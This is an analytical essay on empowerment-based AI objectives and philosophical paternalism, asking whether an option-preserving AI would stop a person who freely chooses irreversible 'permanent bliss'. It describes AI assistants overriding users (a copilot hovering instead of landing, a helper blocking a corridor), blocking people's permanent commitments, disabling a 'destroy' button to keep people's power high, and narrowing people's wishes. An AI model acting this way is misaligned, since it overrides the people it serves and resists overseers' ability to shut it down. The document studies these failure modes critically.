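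Each person played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and in 33% with the one that earned the bonus, which tended to slow the craft down and steady it. The bonus had a weight of only 0.001. When Du and colleagues made the weight too high, the copilot tended to override the player, who wanted to land, and hover in the air, where the craft was easier to control. They give no figures for how often this happened, but they acknowledge that it could prevent landing altogether.

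In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) found a similar problem on a grid. They trained one agent, the helper, to maximise the choice of another, the leader. They measured choice by the variety of places the leader could reach. The leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor and could get there without help, as long as the helper stayed out of the way.

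Two settings controlled how far ahead the helper looked. The look-ahead was the number of steps over which the helper counted the places the leader could reach, and Franzmeyer and colleagues tried 1, 3 and 12. The discount factor set how much the leader's choice at later moments mattered, and they tried 0.1 and 0.7. With the high discount factor and a short look-ahead, the helper stood at the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader out. The leader had little choice inside the corridor, so the helper's objective gave it a reason to do this. With the same discount factor and a long look-ahead, the helper moved to a distant cell and let the leader pass.

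The rival method from Du and colleagues did not follow this pattern. It left the corridor clear at a look-ahead of 1 but blocked it at 3 and 12. In finer tests of look-aheads from 1 to 12, it left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspected that its approximate measure mixed the helper's own empowerment with the leader's.

These were toy environments, and the helpers often behaved well. In a game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained three helpers to maximise a leader's choice, and they protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Still, the corridor result is a small example of an AI keeping someone from their goal in order to preserve their options.

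### Why looking further ahead makes bliss worse

A longer look-ahead solves the corridor problem because the leader can come back. Over a single step, an agent in a corridor can move forwards, move backwards or stay where it is, while an agent in open space can also move sideways. Over twelve steps, which is effectively unlimited on such a small grid, an agent in the corridor can walk out and go almost anywhere. Entering the corridor then removes few of the leader's options, while blocking the entrance puts part of the grid out of reach, so the helper no longer has a reason to stand there.

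Nobody can leave permanent bliss, so looking further ahead only increases the loss of options. If each of the eight daily options leads to a different future, a person in ordinary life has 3 bits over one day, 30 bits over ten days and 300 bits over a hundred. A person in bliss has 0 bits over any period. Raising the discount factor has a similar effect, because it gives more weight to later days, when the person in bliss still has no options.

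Franzmeyer and colleagues see avoiding absorbing states as an advantage of their approach. They argue that being able to reach many future states is useful for almost any goal and includes self-preservation, which they gloss as "avoiding absorbent states". This makes sense when the absorbing state is an accidental death, but the measure would treat an absorbing state that someone had chosen no differently.

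The hovering lander falls between the corridor and bliss. If the craft could take off again, a longer look-ahead would make landing seem to reduce empowerment less, but this does not help if landing ends the round. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the weight on empowerment low, so that the reward for landing mattered more. A similar remedy for permanent bliss would require designers to reward the AI when people got what they asked for, which is the kind of goal that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

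### A theorem about empowerment and reward

Assistance through empowerment makes sense only if more control generally helps people to get what they want. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proved a result of this kind. They used a variant called effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence the future when the person behaves as they actually do, instead of in the way that would show the most influence. Their assistant maximises the discounted sum of this quantity over time. In simplified notation, the theorem states that

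√E ≤ (β/*e*) × J

where E is the discounted sum of effective empowerment, J is the reward the person achieves on average, *e* is about 2.72, and β measures how consistently the person picks better actions over worse ones. If an assistant gives people a lot of effective empowerment, their average reward cannot be very low.

The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world, and that people are imperfectly rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. It also assumes that the discount factor is close to 1 and that the world is ergodic, meaning that a person can eventually reach any state.

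Permanent bliss conflicts with ergodicity, because a person who has entered it can never reach any other state. One step of the proof relies on the distant future settling into a pattern that does not depend on the person's current state. If bliss exists, that future depends heavily on whether the person has already entered it. Myers and colleagues note that a world that regularly restarts from a random state meets the condition automatically. Human lives do not restart this way, though many games do.

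Even where the theorem holds, it would not show that blocking bliss serves the person who wants it. The guarantee is only for the average over all the goals someone might have, so an assistant could do well on average while frustrating a particular person. Also, although high empowerment guarantees some reward, low empowerment does not imply low reward. Someone who asks for permanent bliss expects to get exactly what they want while having no empowerment.

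The AI in the worked example becomes much stricter under effective empowerment. The original formula gives the person 0.17 bits for having bliss available, even if they never take it. Effective empowerment gives them nothing for an option they never take, because an action that never happens has no influence. If there is a small chance *p* that they take it, taking it carries roughly log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, since rarer events are more surprising, but loses 300 bits of future empowerment. If the person otherwise chooses evenly among the eight ordinary options, leaving bliss available increases effective empowerment only when *p* is below about one in 10⁹⁰. In practice, the AI would block bliss for anyone who might conceivably choose it.

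Heitzig and Potham say that a robot maximising a discounted version of channel capacity, as Myers and colleagues' method does, "would obey right away" when given an irreversible order, instead of asking for confirmation. This doesn't show that an AI would let someone choose bliss, because their robot chooses only how many confirmations to ask for and has to carry out the order in the end. Asking again only delays the outcome, and discounting makes a later outcome worth less. An AI that can block bliss indefinitely has no similar reason to hurry, because it gains 3 bits for every day that the person remains in ordinary life.

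### Commitments that fall short of bliss

Myers and colleagues recognise that their objective could conflict with what people want. They write that a family with a child has far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but that nobody wants an AI to stop people from having children. They describe such conflicts as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment.

Suppose the ninth option in the worked example is now a lasting commitment that leaves the person with four options a day instead of eight. They would then have 2 bits on every later day, compared with none under permanent bliss. With a discount factor of 0.99, the AI blocks the commitment if the chance that the person makes it on a given day is above about one in 580. If the commitment removes just one of their eight options, the AI still blocks it when that chance is above about one in 110.

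A child also gives a family new things to do, and people make many commitments because doing so opens up other possibilities. An AI that counted these gains would block fewer commitments. But the calculation shows that permanent bliss is only the extreme case of a general problem. An AI that maximises the sum of future options has some reason to stop any choice that permanently reduces them, such as entering a monastery or settling in a remote village.

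Making the AI short-sighted would be one way to avoid this. But in Myers and colleagues' tests on a grid with movable obstacles, an assistant that considered only the present step performed far worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9. Removing an obstacle can take several moves, and an assistant has to look ahead to see why the first is worthwhile. Designers therefore have a practical reason to build in the foresight that leads an AI to block permanent bliss.

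### Assistants trained on empowerment since 2025

More recent work has kept the discounted sum in some settings and dropped it in others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise the discounted sum of one user's effective empowerment in small grids that also contained a bystander. The assistants could move boxes that blocked people's paths. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a comparison assistant, such as one that acted at random, in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids.

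The assistants' objective left out the bystander's options, though they were not trying to harm anyone. In the standard case, whose options the AI counts could therefore matter as much as how it counts them. An assistant that worked only for the person would have the reasons set out in the worked example to keep them out of permanent bliss, but one that worked only for the person's employer would have no such reason of its own unless the employer's options depended on that person.

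Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to a language model that helps people write code. Coding assistants often suggest a long passage that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and undo. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

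They trained the assistant on existing programs. At each point in a program, a language model estimated how predictable the following text was, and the assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose probability met a threshold, which was one in sixteen in the version they tested on people. They reasoned that a programmer who types predictable text has little influence over how the program turns out. If the assistant writes that text, the programmer reaches the next real choice sooner.

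Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the one trained on empowerment. It was less intrusive, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333 from the ordinary assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

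It is less clear that this applies to permanent bliss. Ellis and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the assistant was trained without regard to what the programmer could do later. In their model of the task, the programmer can also finish at any time and enter a final state where nothing more happens. This is the closest thing in the study to an absorbing state, and the assistant cannot prevent it. The assistant respects people's decisions partly because it does not plan ahead and cannot take options away.

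Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could predict when a person would take an action and then take it for them. If someone has asked for permanent bliss and confirmed the request several times, their next step is easy to predict. An agent that worked this way and had no concern for the person's later options might start the procedure before they did.

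## Can the objective be rewritten so that the person's own choice stands?

An AI that adds up people's future options blocks permanent bliss because its objective treats every loss of options alike, whether the cause is the AI, an accident or the person's own choice. Designers could try to make the objective distinguish these cases. They could hold the AI responsible only for the losses it causes, by comparing what people can do with what they could have done if the AI had done nothing. Or they could replace empowerment with a measure of power that rises when the AI obeys people's orders.

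### Taking the sushi off the belt

The first idea comes from research on side effects, which are changes an AI makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. A designer who tells a robot to carry a box across a room wants it to go round any vase in its way, but may not think to say so. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, proposed giving the AI a second reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. A robot that breaks the vase can never put flowers in it, so it loses part of this reward.

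These are the AI's own options, whereas an option-preserving AI counts people's options. But the second reward creates the same difficulty as maximising empowerment. Anything that rules out a later task lowers the reward, even if the AI didn't cause it. For example, if a person eats some food, the AI can no longer do any task that involves that food, so it has an incentive to take the food away first.

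Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which means departing from the AI's default conduct, or baseline policy, for any reason other than its task. To test for an incentive to interfere, they remove the reward for the task. The incentive exists if the AI could then score higher by departing from the baseline policy than by following it.

In their smallest example, the world moves by default from its starting state into a final state it can never leave, but the AI can keep it in the starting state. A later task might require either state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the AI has an incentive to keep the world in its starting state unless the later task is at least a hundred times as likely to require the final state as the starting one. A person about to enter permanent bliss is in much the same position as this world.

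The remedy is to reward the AI only for tasks that would still have been possible if it had followed the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has done so from the beginning. For each possible later task, the AI and the reference agent both set out from wherever they are, and the AI earns nothing until both have reached the goal. If the AI needs *n* steps and the reference agent needs *m*, the reward is

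γ^max(*n*, *m*)

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. The larger of *n* and *m* is never less than *m*, so the AI can never earn more than γ^*m*. It earns exactly that by following the baseline itself. Since this holds for every task at every moment, no other policy can do better when there is no task reward, and the incentive to interfere disappears. The proof assumes a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result.

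Krakovna and colleagues also tested the remedy in a small grid with a conveyor belt. The AI had to reach a goal cell. Each time the AI moved, the belt carried a dish of sushi one cell further, and a person ate the sushi if it reached the end. The AI could take the shortest path or interfere by taking a longer one on which it pushed the sushi off the belt. With the second reward and no baseline, the AI interfered once in every episode, but it never did so with a baseline.

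Those agents calculated the second reward exactly, which takes too much memory in larger worlds. When a neural network estimated the reward instead, the AI interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. An AI with no second reward also left the sushi alone, but it broke the vase in a companion test. The AI that used the exact reward with a baseline left the sushi alone and did not break the vase.

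### A baseline for bliss

To apply this to people, designers could replace the AI's later tasks with the person's possible goals. The AI would get credit only for goals that the person can reach now and could have reached by default. Suppose there are eight ordinary goals and a ninth, permanent bliss, and the person has firmly decided on bliss. The table shows how many goals earn credit, ignoring discounting.

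| The person | What happens by default | Credit if the AI keeps them in ordinary life | Credit if they enter bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reach bliss without the AI | They enter bliss | 0 | 1 |
| Can reach bliss only with the AI's help | They stay in ordinary life | 8 | 0 |

If the person can reach bliss alone, they will have no ordinary goals left by default. The AI gets no credit for preserving those goals and would lose the credit for bliss by stepping in, so it leaves the person alone. If the person needs the AI's help, it declines, because they keep all eight ordinary goals by default and helping would destroy those goals.

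Adding a baseline improves on the previous section's worked example because it removes the AI's reason to stop people, but it still gives no weight to what they want. Someone who can walk to a clinic can choose permanent bliss, but the AI will not help a paralysed person who needs its help to get there, even if that person has thought about the choice for longer. Whether refusing to help amounts to forbidding the choice is a separate question.

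The result also depends on what counts as the AI's task. Interference means departing from the baseline for a purpose other than the task, and Krakovna and colleagues give the second reward the greatest weight that still lets the AI complete its task. If an operator made the person's request the task and set the weight by the same rule, the AI would perform the procedure, and the decision would rest with whoever assigns its tasks.

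### People who have not made up their minds

The proof no longer applies when the outcome is uncertain. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. They want the AI to let the vase fall if the person knocks it over and to avoid breaking it otherwise. An average over what might have happened cannot distinguish between these cases.

Bliss raises the same difficulty. Suppose a person can reach bliss without help and has an even chance of choosing it. In the algorithm that Krakovna and colleagues use, random events in the reference world are independent of those in the real world, so the person in the reference world enters bliss half the time, whatever the real person does.

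If the AI blocks bliss, the real person always has the eight ordinary goals, and the reference person shares them half the time, for an average credit of 4. If the AI stands aside, both are in ordinary life only a quarter of the time, for an average credit of 2. Bliss, which both can always reach, adds 1, for a total of 3. The AI therefore earns more credit by blocking. It would respect people who had firmly decided on bliss but stop people who were still undecided.

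A better objective would compare what the person does with what that same person would have done if the AI had left them alone. Standing aside would then earn 9 when they stay in ordinary life and 1 when they enter bliss, an average of 5, while blocking would earn 4. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, in which chance events turn out the same way in both worlds, but they do not see how to carry it out outside a simulation. With a real person, the AI would need to know what they would have chosen without its interference.

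### Why the same repair may fail for empowerment

These calculations use a list of named goals. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that designers can repair empowerment in the same way, because it measures how many outcomes a person can bring about but not which ones. If designers penalised an AI whenever empowerment fell below its default level, the AI could put a vase on the conveyor belt in place of the sushi, and the number of outcomes might stay the same. The AI would then not be penalised when the vase broke.

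An AI with this penalty would let a determined person enter bliss, since the default level is already 0 bits. But it could also replace the option of bliss with a useless switch for someone who valued having that option, without penalty, because they would still have nine options. To protect a particular choice, the objective has to record what the choice is.

### What counts as doing nothing?

In a grid, doing nothing means staying in the same cell. Krakovna said in an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP that doing nothing is "not so well defined" in the real world. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Starting the comparison earlier may not help, because the car could already have been moving when the AI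 took over from a human driver.

The same problem would be much larger for an AI that already ran hospitals, power stations and food deliveries. If it stopped, people who depended on it would lose most of what they could do, so a baseline of doing nothing would protect very little. Suppose a person could achieve only two goals without the AI's services. If the AI put that person into permanent bliss, even against their will, it would lose credit for only those two goals.

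Designers could instead define the default as normal service. But they would have to decide whether normal service includes access to bliss, and that decision would largely determine what the AI did. Krakovna and colleagues want the baseline to represent what happens by default, even if the result is bad, because the AI did not cause that result. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that is safe, perhaps one that experts have designed. Experts who thought permanent bliss was a disaster could write its prevention into the default, and the AI would block bliss without interfering in the technical sense.

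The starting point of the comparison also matters. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an AI opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the AI closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default if the AI does nothing from that point on. An AI that uses this as its baseline therefore has no incentive to prevent the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues recommend instead comparing the AI's conduct with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the beginning.

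Suppose an AI invented the equipment for permanent bliss while working on treatments for pain, and someone is about to use it. Under the latest-moment comparison, the AI should stand aside. Under the comparison that Krakovna and colleagues recommend, the AI would count as causing the loss of options, because the equipment would not exist without the AI, and so it would have a reason to prevent that loss. A very capable AI would have contributed to most new technology, so this comparison could restore much of the prohibition.

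Comparing the actual world with one in which the AI never acted also becomes less meaningful over time. Krakovna pointed out in the AXRP interview that the two worlds differ more and more as the AI keeps acting. Designers could restart the comparison whenever the AI finishes part of its work, but she called this ad hoc.

### Power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham change how the AI measures power rather than asking who caused a loss of options. Their 2026 objective counts the goals a person could attain, and it has five steps.

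The first step gives each person a capability *C* for each possible goal. If the goal already holds, *C* is 1. Otherwise,

*C*(now) = γₕ × the expected value of *C* at the next moment

where γₕ is a discount factor for the person, so that goals they can attain sooner count for more. If the world reaches its end without the goal, *C* is 0. The calculation assumes that the person is pursuing this goal and that the AI behaves as it really would. If the AI would always refuse to help with something that only it can do, the person's capability for that goal is 0.

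The second step combines these capabilities into the person's individual power:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (Heitzig and Potham suggest 2), which gives more weight to goals the person can reliably attain. Someone with eight attainable goals has 3 bits if every attempt succeeds immediately, but only log₂ (8 × 0.81), or 2.70 bits, if one attempt in ten fails. In permanent bliss, the person attains the goal of being in bliss and can attain no other, so they have log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

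The third step combines everyone's power at a given moment:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

This sum runs over people. The parameter ξ sets the aversion to inequality, so a higher value gives more weight to people with the least power.

The fourth step looks ahead:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^*t* × 2^(−η*P*ₜ))^ρ]

Here *P*ₜ is the value of *P* after *t* steps, γᵣ is the AI's own discount factor, and E is the average over possible outcomes. A larger η makes the AI favour steady power over power that rises and falls, and a larger ρ makes it favour certainty.

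In the last step, the AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(E[2^(−*L*′)])^(−β)

where *L*′ is the value of *L* in the state that follows. Better actions are more probable, but the AI does not always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham chose this deliberately because their measure will probably miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it completely might damage them.

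### An AI that asks again and then obeys

Because *C* depends on how the AI would actually respond, the AI can increase a person's power by carrying out their orders. Heitzig and Potham prove a result about following orders when a person wants the AI to do one of two things but sometimes gives the wrong order by mistake. The AI can require the person to repeat the order before it acts, and start again if the orders don't match.

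Suppose the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, their capability for the goal they have in mind is 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation, their capability rises to 0.964. With two confirmations, it falls to 0.958, because the delay and the extra chances to make a mistake outweigh the gain in accuracy. The best policy is therefore to act after the person has confirmed the order once.

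One confirmation reduces the chance that the AI eventually carries out the wrong order from 10% to about 1.2%. If the person were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9999, the AI would ask for three confirmations. Asking for confirmation would be a sensible precaution before any irreversible procedure, but it only guards against slips, such as pressing the wrong button. It would not detect that someone who chose bliss deliberately might have wanted something else ten years later.

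The proof also assumes γᵣ is 0, so the AI ignores everything the person could do in the future. That assumption removes the main reason to block permanent bliss, just as counting only today's options did in the worked example.

### When future power counts

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI, if it cares about the future, to withhold the means of self-harm from anyone likely to use them, but they say they have not analysed this case formally. In the 2025 version of their objective, they add that the person must be "sufficiently rational". The adult in the standard case could meet that condition, but would fail the condition of being unlikely to use the means, because they fully intend to use them.

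The formulas support this expectation when applied to bliss. For one person with eight ordinary goals, with ξ, η and ρ set to 1 and delays in reaching the goals left out, the sum inside *L* works like a daily penalty. The penalty is 1/8 in ordinary life, 1/9 if bliss is also available, and 1 in bliss. If the AI's discount factor is 0.99, the penalties for all later days total 12.5 in ordinary life and 100 in bliss.

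The AI therefore has a strong reason to block a determined person. It also has a reason to block anyone whose daily chance of choosing bliss is above about one in 6,200. The limit for plain empowerment is one in 1,750. The new measure is stricter because it gives a day with very little power a much larger penalty than an ordinary day.

Since the AI does not always take the best action, it would occasionally let the person choose permanent bliss. With β at 5, the value Heitzig and Potham used in their 2025 experiment, this would happen about once in 30,000 requests. The person would get their wish by chance, and someone with a much weaker wish would have the same odds.

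In the 2025 version, the AI assumes that people's goals might change at any time and treats all possible goals as equally likely. If bliss were one of nine possible goals, the AI would assume that everyone had a one-in-nine chance of wanting it at any moment, and would have a reason to block it for everyone. The AI would need a better model of human behaviour, for example one that included people's habits, to predict that most people would not choose bliss.

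The closest result Heitzig and Potham prove for an AI that values future power involves two buttons, one that pauses the AI and one that destroys it. The person has more power with the AI's help, so they lose some power temporarily by pausing it and permanently by destroying it. For most values of the parameters, the AI disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press either button or depends too much on the AI's help.

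In one numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. Unless the chance of destruction is negligible, the AI leaves only the pause button working if the chance that the person will press it at each step is below about one in eleven, and disables both buttons if the chance is higher. By analogy, the AI might let someone spend a weekend in artificial pleasure but keep them out of permanent bliss. The analogy probably understates the difference, because destroying the AI reduces this person's power by a tenth, while permanent bliss would eliminate it.

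### Protecting people with the least power

An AI that serves many people has to combine their power somehow, most simply by adding it up. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this with one user and one bystander. Rewarding an assistant for the sum of their empowerment reduced the harm to the bystander, but the user achieved less of what they wanted. A later version of the paper examined 106 layouts in which an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's. Rewarding it for both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

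With more people, one person's very large loss can have little effect on the sum. Suppose 1,000 people have 3 bits each, and one of them enters permanent bliss. The total falls by 0.1%, from 3,000 bits to 2,997. An AI could restore the total by giving three other people one more bit each.

Heitzig and Potham designed their aggregate to prevent such trades. When the one person enters bliss, the aggregate falls by about 0.01 bits if ξ is 1 and by about 20 bits if ξ is 10. With ξ at 10, the person with 0 bits accounts for nearly all of the sum inside *P*, even though the other 999 people are still in ordinary life.

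If the AI could keep the person out of bliss without any loss to anyone, it would have a reason to do so at either setting of ξ. The value of ξ matters when prevention involves a loss. At ξ = 1, the AI would accept a loss of about 0.01 bits for each of the 1,000 people to keep one person out. At ξ = 10, it would accept a fall from 3 bits to 1 bit for everybody, so it would prefer a thousand people with two options each to 999 people with eight options each and one who had chosen bliss.

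There are good reasons for some aversion to inequality. Heitzig and Potham worry about some people depriving others of power, and they connect their formula with the idea that individuals have minimal rights that no gain to others can outweigh. For example, if ξ is 10 and 1,024 people each have a single two-way choice, no gain to the other 1,023 can make up for taking away one person's choice.

But the aggregate depends only on how much power each person has, not on whether they gave up power willingly. Heitzig and Potham derive it from conditions that include anonymity, which means that it makes no difference who has which amount. The more strongly the formula protects the worst off, the more strongly it protects a person who wants to enter bliss from their own decision.

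The objective could stop counting people who have consented to permanent bliss, but the AI would then have a strong incentive to recommend bliss to the people whose lives offered them least. Every person in the sum inside *P* lowers the aggregate, and those with the least power lower it most, so removing one of them raises it. With ξ at 10, an AI that persuaded one person with 0 bits in a group of 1,000 to consent could raise the group's aggregate by about 20 bits.

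Designers could instead freeze each person's score at its level before the choice. This would remove the reward for recruiting people, and the AI would no longer count bliss as a loss. But the designers would have to decide which choices qualified, because the formula does not specify this.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using power as a limit on an assistant, which would do what its user asked provided that people's aggregate power did not fall in the long run. In the group of 1,000, with ξ at 1, the assistant could carry out the request if each of the other 999 people gained about 0.01 bits. With ξ at 10, no gain to the others would be enough. Under this rule, whether a person got what they asked for would depend on how much power strangers gained.

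### Adding what the person wants

At the end of their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest combining their approach with assistance games, in which an AI learns what a person wants from their behaviour. The AI would weight each possible goal by its current estimate of how probable that goal is, instead of weighting all goals equally. By adjusting how quickly the AI learned and forgot, developers could produce anything from an AI that only empowers people to one that only assists them.

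This is the first change that gives the person's wish a direct effect. Let *w* be the AI's estimate of the probability that the person's goal is permanent bliss. If the AI blocks bliss, the goals the person can still attain have a total weight of 1 − *w*. If the AI allows bliss, the person attains only that goal, which has weight *w*. Bliss therefore scores higher once *w* is above one half, however long it lasts, provided that the estimate does not change.

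Suppose the AI starts by treating the nine goals as equally likely. Suppose also that people who want bliss ask for it nine times in ten, and everyone else asks for it by mistake one time in ten. After one request, *w* is 53%, which is just enough, and after a second it is 91%. If the AI instead started by assuming, more realistically, that one person in a million wants permanent bliss, it would need seven requests.

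This calculation treats each request as independent evidence, which is often wrong. A depressed person might ask seven times for the same bad reason, and the AI would be nearly as confident as if they had seven separate reasons to choose bliss. If the AI learned more slowly, it would be more cautious, but a person with a settled wish would have to wait longer.

The rate of forgetting matters at least as much. Because people's goals change, the AI might expect its present estimate to become less reliable and drift back towards equal weights. It would then predict that, some years after entering bliss, the person would probably want one of the eight goals they could no longer reach. If the AI forgot quickly enough, it would block bliss again, even when it was almost certain what the person wanted now.

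A pure assistant avoids this but brings back the older danger that an AI could change what people want. The weighted measure gives the highest possible score both to someone who can attain every goal they might have and to someone who wants only bliss and is already in it. An AI that could influence people's wishes would therefore lose nothing by narrowing them until bliss satisfied them, much as in Muehlhauser and Helm's scenario of rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground. Heitzig and Potham's original measure does not reward this, because it counts goals whether or not the person has them.

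## Is stopping the person paternalistic if the aim is to protect freedom?

Most objections to paternalism target people who claim to know what is good for someone else. An option-preserving AI does not have to make that claim. It could stop a person from entering permanent bliss and give keeping them free as its only reason. John Stuart Mill rejected almost all paternalism, but he used much the same reasoning against letting people sell themselves into slavery.

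### Free not to be free

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people, and never just for the adult's own good. Yet he approves of laws that void contracts to become a slave, arguing that a principle meant to protect liberty does not have to leave anyone "free not to be free". He says we normally leave people alone out of consideration for their liberty, since their choices are evidence of what they find desirable or at least endurable, and they usually do best by pursuing their good in their own way. But someone who sells themselves into slavery gives up all later use of their liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting them decide. Afterwards, their staying is no evidence that slavery suits them, because they cannot leave.

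One defense of this conclusion is Mill's stated argument that liberty cannot justify a choice that abolishes liberty, however carefully the person made it. The other is that people so rarely enter such contracts voluntarily that the law should refuse them all.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg sets out the argument about voluntariness in *Harm to Self* (1986). Slavery is total and irreversible, so a court would need very strong proof that the person had agreed to it freely. The tests would be expensive and might still fail. A state could reasonably presume that nobody ever consents, on the principle that it is better to turn away a hundred willing slaves than to enslave one unwilling person. Richard Arneson, whom Feinberg quotes, adds that people who sell themselves tend to bargain from weakness, like someone in a famine who will pay any price for a loaf of bread. Feinberg replies that some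 would not be desperate, such as a person who accepts slavery for ten million dollars and gives the money to medical research.

This argument might support a general ban on permanent bliss if nobody could reliably tell who had chosen it freely. But it gives no reason to stop the person in the standard case, who is informed and has asked freely. If anything in Mill justifies stopping that person, it is his claim that freedom does not include the freedom to give it up.

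Mill's argument about slavery closely fits permanent bliss. A person who enters it also gives up all later use of their liberty in a single act, and the fact that they stay is no evidence that they would choose to stay. We might have better evidence about how they feel than about how a slave feels, since their brain would show intense pleasure, but Mill's argument concerns what they can still decide.

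Mill thought people should be allowed to accept some serious losses of freedom. He described Mormon polygamy as riveting the chains of half the community, but opposed suppressing it because the women had married voluntarily. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, an extract from the philosopher C. L. Ten's work on Mill, infers that slavery must differ because the slave gives up freedom completely and permanently. By that test, permanent bliss should be treated like slavery. Mill also wrote that his reasons against voluntary slavery were "evidently of far wider application", limited only by the necessities of life, which constantly require us to accept some restrictions. He did not say how large a restriction has to be before those reasons apply.

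### Freedom as an amount

In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin disagrees with part of Mill's argument. He argues that a slave's later captivity does not show that the original choice was bad, and that the person may have been right that the contract served their interests. He thinks the main reason to refuse the contract is to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices. From this he draws what he calls a very narrow principle, that paternalism is justified only "to preserve a wider range of freedom" for the person concerned.

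Dworkin still calls this paternalism. He defines the term roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values. Having future choices is one of a person's interests, so on his account an AI that blocks permanent bliss to keep someone free acts paternalistically, and the appeal to freedom is an attempt to justify the paternalism.

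The justification looks strong in this case. Dworkin focuses particularly on irreversible decisions, especially those that leave a person unable to make reasoned choices afterwards, such as taking drugs that destroy mental capacities. He also quotes Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* on people who decide irrevocably what will be best for them at some distant time. Mill says we should presume that people are good judges of their own interests when they judge from experience, but not when they have no experience yet and cannot reverse the decision if experience shows it was wrong. Ten, discussing the same book, cautions that Mill was mostly defending services that governments should offer and did not recommend coercing adults.

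Dworkin limits the principle in several ways. Many decisions are hard to reverse but not dangerous, and he gives the example of taking up chess, which can use up much of a person's free time for years. The authorities must prove that the harm is real and likely, and they must use any less restrictive method that would work, even if it is expensive. He would rather let two people ruin themselves than unjustly deprive one person of liberty, which is nearly the reverse of the ratio Feinberg suggests for slavery.

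The legal scholar Donald Regan's essay *Justifications for Paternalism* (1974) defends interference that increases a person's freedom overall. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets, for instance, removes one small freedom but may prevent an injury that would remove many larger ones. When Regan revised the essay as *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment* (1983), he wrote that he had reached no general conclusions in which he had much confidence.

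An AI with an objective based on empowerment would also accept a small loss of freedom now for a larger gain later. In the earlier worked example, the AI removed an option worth 0.17 bits a day to protect 3 bits a day. The main difference is that Regan and Dworkin were writing about laws, which a legislature passes one at a time after some debate, while the AI would make this trade in every decision that affected someone's options.

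Arneson objects that this reasoning would justify far too many prohibitions. Death ends all of a person's freedom, so a state that maximised freedom would have to forbid suicide and euthanasia, as well as cigarettes and fried food, because they shorten lives. Feinberg agrees and warns that this supposedly liberal argument would lead to a "Spartan regime" of compulsory health.

An empowerment objective does give this result. Dworkin's essay puts the loss from smoking one to two packs a day at 6.2 years of life. Suppose that someone with eight ordinary options a day would smoke for fifty years if they could. The lost years would have provided about 6,800 bits of empowerment, while having cigarettes as a ninth option for fifty years adds about 3,100. An AI that gave every day equal weight would therefore take the cigarettes away. An AI that heavily discounted the future would leave them, but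 only because losses decades later would count for little.

One way to avoid this is to give more weight to the freedoms that matter most to the person. Someone who loves fried food might then lose more by giving it up than they would gain from a few extra years. But Arneson points out that the result would no longer really measure freedom, because it would measure how far people get what they prefer. Heitzig and Potham's objective changes in the same way if designers weight each goal by the probability that the person has it, because the AI then starts to serve the person's wishes instead of their options.

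### Freedom as a right

Feinberg thinks the argument from slavery is based on a confusion between a person's actual freedom and their autonomy. Actual freedom depends on how many options are open to a person and how many further options those lead to. He compares it to a railway network, where a person is freer if more of the switches are unlocked. Autonomy, which he also calls personal sovereignty, is the right to govern one's own life. A person can use that right to close some of their own options, just as an owner can give away property. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, draws the same distinction and concludes that paternalism may give a person more choices in the future but always reduces their autonomy, because someone else has made the decision.

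Giving a person more options can violate his right to choose. In one of Feinberg's examples, rescuers drag a man, kicking and struggling, over the border from a police state into a liberal democracy. He may have resisted from habit, from loyalty to his family or because he preferred tyranny. He now has many more options, so the rescue would serve the goal of an AI that maximised his empowerment. But the rescuers have violated his right to decide where to live.

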